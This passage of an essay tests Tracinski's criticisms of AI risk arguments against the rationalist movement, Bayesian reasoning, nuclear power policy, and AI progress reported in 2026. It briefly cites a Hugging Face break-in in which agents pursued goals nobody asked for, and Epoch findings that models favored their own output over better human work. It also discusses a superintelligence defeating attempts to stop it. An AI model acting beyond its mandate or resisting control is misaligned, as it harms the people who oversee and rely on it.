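Tracinski finally complains that effective altruism tends to end in "fleecing the rubes." Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, did steal billions of dollars from his customers and investors, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. Tracinski puts Leverage's cryptocurrency, Reserve, in the same category, but neither Laurenson nor Brennan reports any fraud there. Brennan counts the Reserve team among Leverage's healthier groups because its members had a goal in the outside world that they could fail to reach.

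### Long chains of deduction

Objectivists warn against ungrounded deduction, which they call "rationalism." Brennan similarly warns the rationalist community that the longer and more abstract their reasoning is, the less they should believe it, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. Arithmetic supports both warnings. If an argument needs ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

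The Zizians are the clearest example of the error. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. Leverage had closer to the reverse problem, since its members trusted vivid experiences too much. Anders once asked a colleague whether, if a pill made him float off the ground for five minutes each time he took it, he would need a controlled trial to believe it worked. Presumably he wouldn't, but a feeling that someone has passed on a demon is not comparable evidence.

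Carlsmith's estimate of the AI risk already allows for this, so the warning mainly counts against claims of near-certainty. Some steps in the case for worry are also better supported by observation than when Tracinski wrote. The break-in at Hugging Face showed agents pursuing something nobody had asked for. Tracinski's objection is strongest against the final step, in which a superintelligence defeats every attempt to stop it, which nobody has observed.

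### From the believers to the forecast

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument long before Tracinski made it. In a 2007 essay, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence," he pointed out that there would be flying-saucer cults whether or not aliens existed, so the cults are no evidence against aliens. The reasoning is Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the danger is real) ÷ P(evidence if it is not)

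Frightening predictions attract fanatics about equally whether they are true or false, so the presence of fanatics leaves the odds that a prediction is true roughly unchanged.

The same rule also partly supports Tracinski. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, then learns that a member of a close-knit group believes in it. If social pressure would lead that member to believe it nine times in ten when it is true and eight times in ten when it is false, the reader should move only to about 11 percent. If an independent judge would believe it nine times in ten when it is true and three times in ten when it is false, that judge's agreement should move the reader to 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a hundred rationalists who learned the argument from one another are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Jessica Taylor,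 an AI researcher who knew people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists do let others think for them, just not the usual authorities.

Critics make a similar inference from the resemblance to religion. A writer for the Social Science Research Council compares AI doom with older prophecies of chaos followed by paradise, and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as a sign of ancient anxieties. In a 2015 post called "Is Everything a Religion?", Alexander replied to such comparisons that almost any movement has something like prophets, sacred texts and heretics, so finding them in one reveals little about it. Nuclear war would also be an apocalypse, and its resemblance to scripture doesn't make the danger less real. The comparison is stronger against people who hold on to a predicted date or a certainty after events have contradicted it.

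The worry has also spread well beyond the rationalists. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were decades away, but changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. In late 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has similar fears. Neither man came to AI through effective altruism, although some of their arguments about power-seeking machines resemble ones rationalists had developed earlier.

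Paul Christiano is a less independent witness, because he has long been close to both movements. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods became more robust, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. His years of technical work on the problem still give his view some weight. Experts outside these circles also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years, and there is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautioned.

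## His essays on progress, AI forecasts and the phrase "existential risk"

Even if nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, people still have to decide how much caution the danger deserves. Tracinski (2024) comes close to that question in *The Disreputable Optimist*, an essay about the hostile reception of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He hardly discusses AI there, so testing his remarks against AI risk means applying them beyond the essay's main subject.

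### Andreessen's manifesto

The essay first ran in two parts in *The Free Market Futurist*, and The Atlas Society reposted both. In the first part, Tracinski calls Andreessen's manifesto "terrific" and says he agreed with it at nearly every point. He thinks Andreessen should have cut it from 5,000 words to 1,500, and he dislikes its praise of aggression, which he says people should not confuse with ambition. He quotes only hopeful lines about AI, such as the one about "literally making sand think." He neither quotes nor disavows the passage where Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder."

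Tracinski finds Andreessen's list of enemies "a little too scattershot." The list groups "existential risk" with sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and much else, as names for one long campaign against technology. Tracinski agrees about "existential risk," a slogan that in his view hides an anti-progress mindset and "inflates every potential risk up to an apocalypse." But he suspends judgment on "risk management," saying that what would count as rational risk management is too big a question to treat offhand, and he doesn't return to it in the essay. This omission matters for AI because people who want developers to test their models before release would call that risk management.

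The complaint about inflated language fits politicians better than it fits the philosophers who popularized the phrase. Joe Biden often called climate change an existential threat. Nick Bostrom, who defined "existential risk" in 2002, wanted a term that would distinguish the few dangers from which humanity could never recover. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, and all natural dangers together at one in ten thousand. Someone who inflated every risk would not have given such different estimates. Ord's figure for AI may still be much too high, but a critic would need an argument about AI to show that.

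### The precautionary principle and nuclear power

Tracinski thinks Andreessen chooses a better target in the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold a technology back until someone shows it to be safe. Tracinski's wording makes the rule harsher, requiring people to stop a new technology "if we can even imagine any negative effect." Nobody could follow that rule because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in *Laws of Fear* (2005), holding a technology back has dangers too, so a rule against every imaginable danger forbids the ban along with the technology. Governments have often agreed to a weaker version. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they said that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens. That version lets a government weigh the drawbacks of caution, and Tracinski's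 objection does not refute it.

His example of irrational caution is nuclear power, which he calls the "safest, cleanest, and most abundant form of power known to man." He is close to right about safety. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is roughly the same as wind and solar, while coal causes about 25. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that supplied much of the missing power.

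Few people noticed those deaths, since nobody can tell which patients with heart or lung disease would otherwise have lived. Regulators get blamed for letting a dangerous reactor run but usually not for closing a safe one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. The same could easily happen with AI. If an agency delays a good diagnostic program for two years, nobody will be able to identify the people who died because of the delay.

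Nuclear power is a poor guide, though, to harms that nobody can undo. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but the Soviet authorities evacuated the area, engineers elsewhere studied the failure, and other countries kept running reactors. Nuclear power's good record is also partly due to precautions, such as the heavy containment buildings that Western reactors had and Chernobyl lacked. The record therefore supports building reactors with such safeguards, but it can't show how they would have done without them.

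The evidence that drew Tracinski to the study of progress has much the same problem. In his essay on the Berkeley conference, he recalls looking at graphs of global wealth and well-being in the early 2000s and noticing that the Second World War "hardly registered as a blip." He concludes that progress can persist through disasters, which is true if enough people survive with enough of their knowledge. But nobody would be left to update such a graph after human extinction, so a long rising line is very weak evidence that extinction won't happen.

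Andreessen's remark about murder allows a rough calculation. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would save all of them. Delaying it by a year would then cost 0.7 percent of the people alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so on this count the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points:

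lives saved by waiting − lives lost by waiting = 8.2 billion × (reduction in risk) − 60 million

A one-year delay that cut the risk by two percentage points would save about 100 million lives on balance, while one that cut it by a tenth of a point would lose about 50 million. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, and counting the poverty and illness of people who survive the year would strengthen the case for haste. The case for delay does not require a high probability of doom, but it does require that people use the time to make AI safer. A reactor accident cannot kill everyone, so reducing the risk from nuclear power would save far fewer lives, and Tracinski's conclusion is much easier to reach there.

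People devoted to growth could also accept caution on practical grounds, because even a small early accident can turn the public against a technology they want to spread. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, had answered Andreessen by arguing that the public turned against growth in the 1970s because of the damage reckless growth had done. Tracinski calls Klein's approach "moral appeasement" and asks what nuclear power ever did to earn such suspicion. That is a good reply to Klein's history. But the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 helped to stop reactor building in the United States for decades, even though it killed nobody, according to the official inquiries. Reactor orders had already been falling before the accident.

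### Technologists who fear AI

Tracinski's charge of an anti-progress mindset is a claim about motives, and it is hard to apply to people who have spent their careers on technology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a widely read introduction to neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes coming to doubt that he should have done this work, and even considering taking the neural networks book offline.

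Nielsen worries that scientific research will one day reveal what he calls recipes for ruin, which are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary training do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one now. But before physicists understood the nucleus, nobody would have believed that two lumps of inert metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery of such recipes.

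He cares less than Yudkowsky does about whether the machine rebels, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. His fear is about the people who build and use the machines, and Tracinski himself advised watching them.

Nielsen does not describe in detail how the catastrophe would happen. He argues that any route people can spell out today is one they didn't need a superintelligence to find, and that anyone who did find a workable route would be wise to keep quiet. Both points are fair, but they would be equally true if no route existed. He concedes that it is reasonable to ask for more, since Szilard and Einstein brought Roosevelt specific claims about fission rather than a hunch. Tracinski's complaint about deductions detached from observation has some force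 here. The observations Nielsen can offer come from the history of physics, in which discoveries have more than once released powers that well-informed people thought impossible.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits the charge even less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also shares some of Tracinski's distaste for the doomers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and says that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024.

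By that autumn, however, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

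A company that sells AI has mixed motives for warning about it. Amodei himself says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and a law that also slowed its rivals would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Six weeks is also a short delay, though Amodei, in the passage StanislavKrym reprinted, calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, while Amodei's fear could be mistaken, it is hard to attribute to a dislike of progress.

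Tracinski has published no known response to either man. He would have little reason to object to the delay, because it is a private company's decision about its own product. He would probably oppose the proposed laws, since he ends his essay by warning against letting people try new ideas only after "a long approval process." But he left open the question of how to manage risk rationally, which includes whether a particular audit is an obstruction or a sensible precaution.

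### The forecast of 2024

In Berkeley, Tracinski raised a different objection, to the enthusiasts' sense of timing. He felt he was at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations," the point on the consulting firm Gartner's curve just before excitement about a new technology collapses. Everyone, he wrote, was projecting the recent rate of improvement into the future and assuming that no "unknown or unappreciated barrier" stood between ChatGPT and human-like intelligence. He didn't specify a date or a test, so judging his accuracy takes some interpretation.

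Tracinski's doubt was reasonable that autumn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up a model's initial training had leveled off. The same month, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Tracinski could also consistently trust the long-run graphs of human progress while distrusting the curve for AI, because many technologies together produced the growth of the last two centuries, and any one of them may stall.

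In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes waking up on November 20, 2026 to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two numbers that can be computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, but the two still differ only in their signs. Computers can find determinants quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts, and the conjecture was that permanents allow no comparable shortcut.

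To prove it, one has to show that the number of additions and multiplications eventually outgrows every polynomial *n*^*k*, where *n* is the number of rows. As Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of the form

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c* > 0.

Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, the bound outgrows every polynomial. OpenAI's slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, does too. Both proofs come with Lean versions. On the same day, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points, and credited the main ideas entirely to AI. Aaronson's wife had once spent about two years on that problem.

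Tracinski was wrong to doubt that the gains would continue, at least in mathematics and related fields. If Sutskever was right about initial training, Tracinski can still claim that developers faced an extra obstacle. They overcame it largely by training models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method that suits mathematics unusually well. Testing his doubt about human-like intelligence requires work that is harder to grade.

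OpenAI has tried to measure this among its own researchers in the November installment of *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. The agents also did far better at watching training runs for problems (79 percent) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25 percent). People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the September installment of *Research acceleration* (2026).

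Epoch AI got a result more favorable to Tracinski's argument when it tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system meant to work unsupervised.

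This part of his doubt still stands. AI in late 2026 cannot reliably do an ordinary research job to a good employer's standard, although it can prove theorems that defeated experts for decades. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He counts only computer work, and still finds areas where the model falls well behind people.

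The remaining gap is not necessarily a barrier, since models can fall short of a standard while steadily improving toward it. A barrier should make scores stop rising, and Epoch's results so far are mixed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 65 percent of the available points. In November, OpenAI's next model again averaged 65 percent, while Anthropic's reached 82 percent, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.
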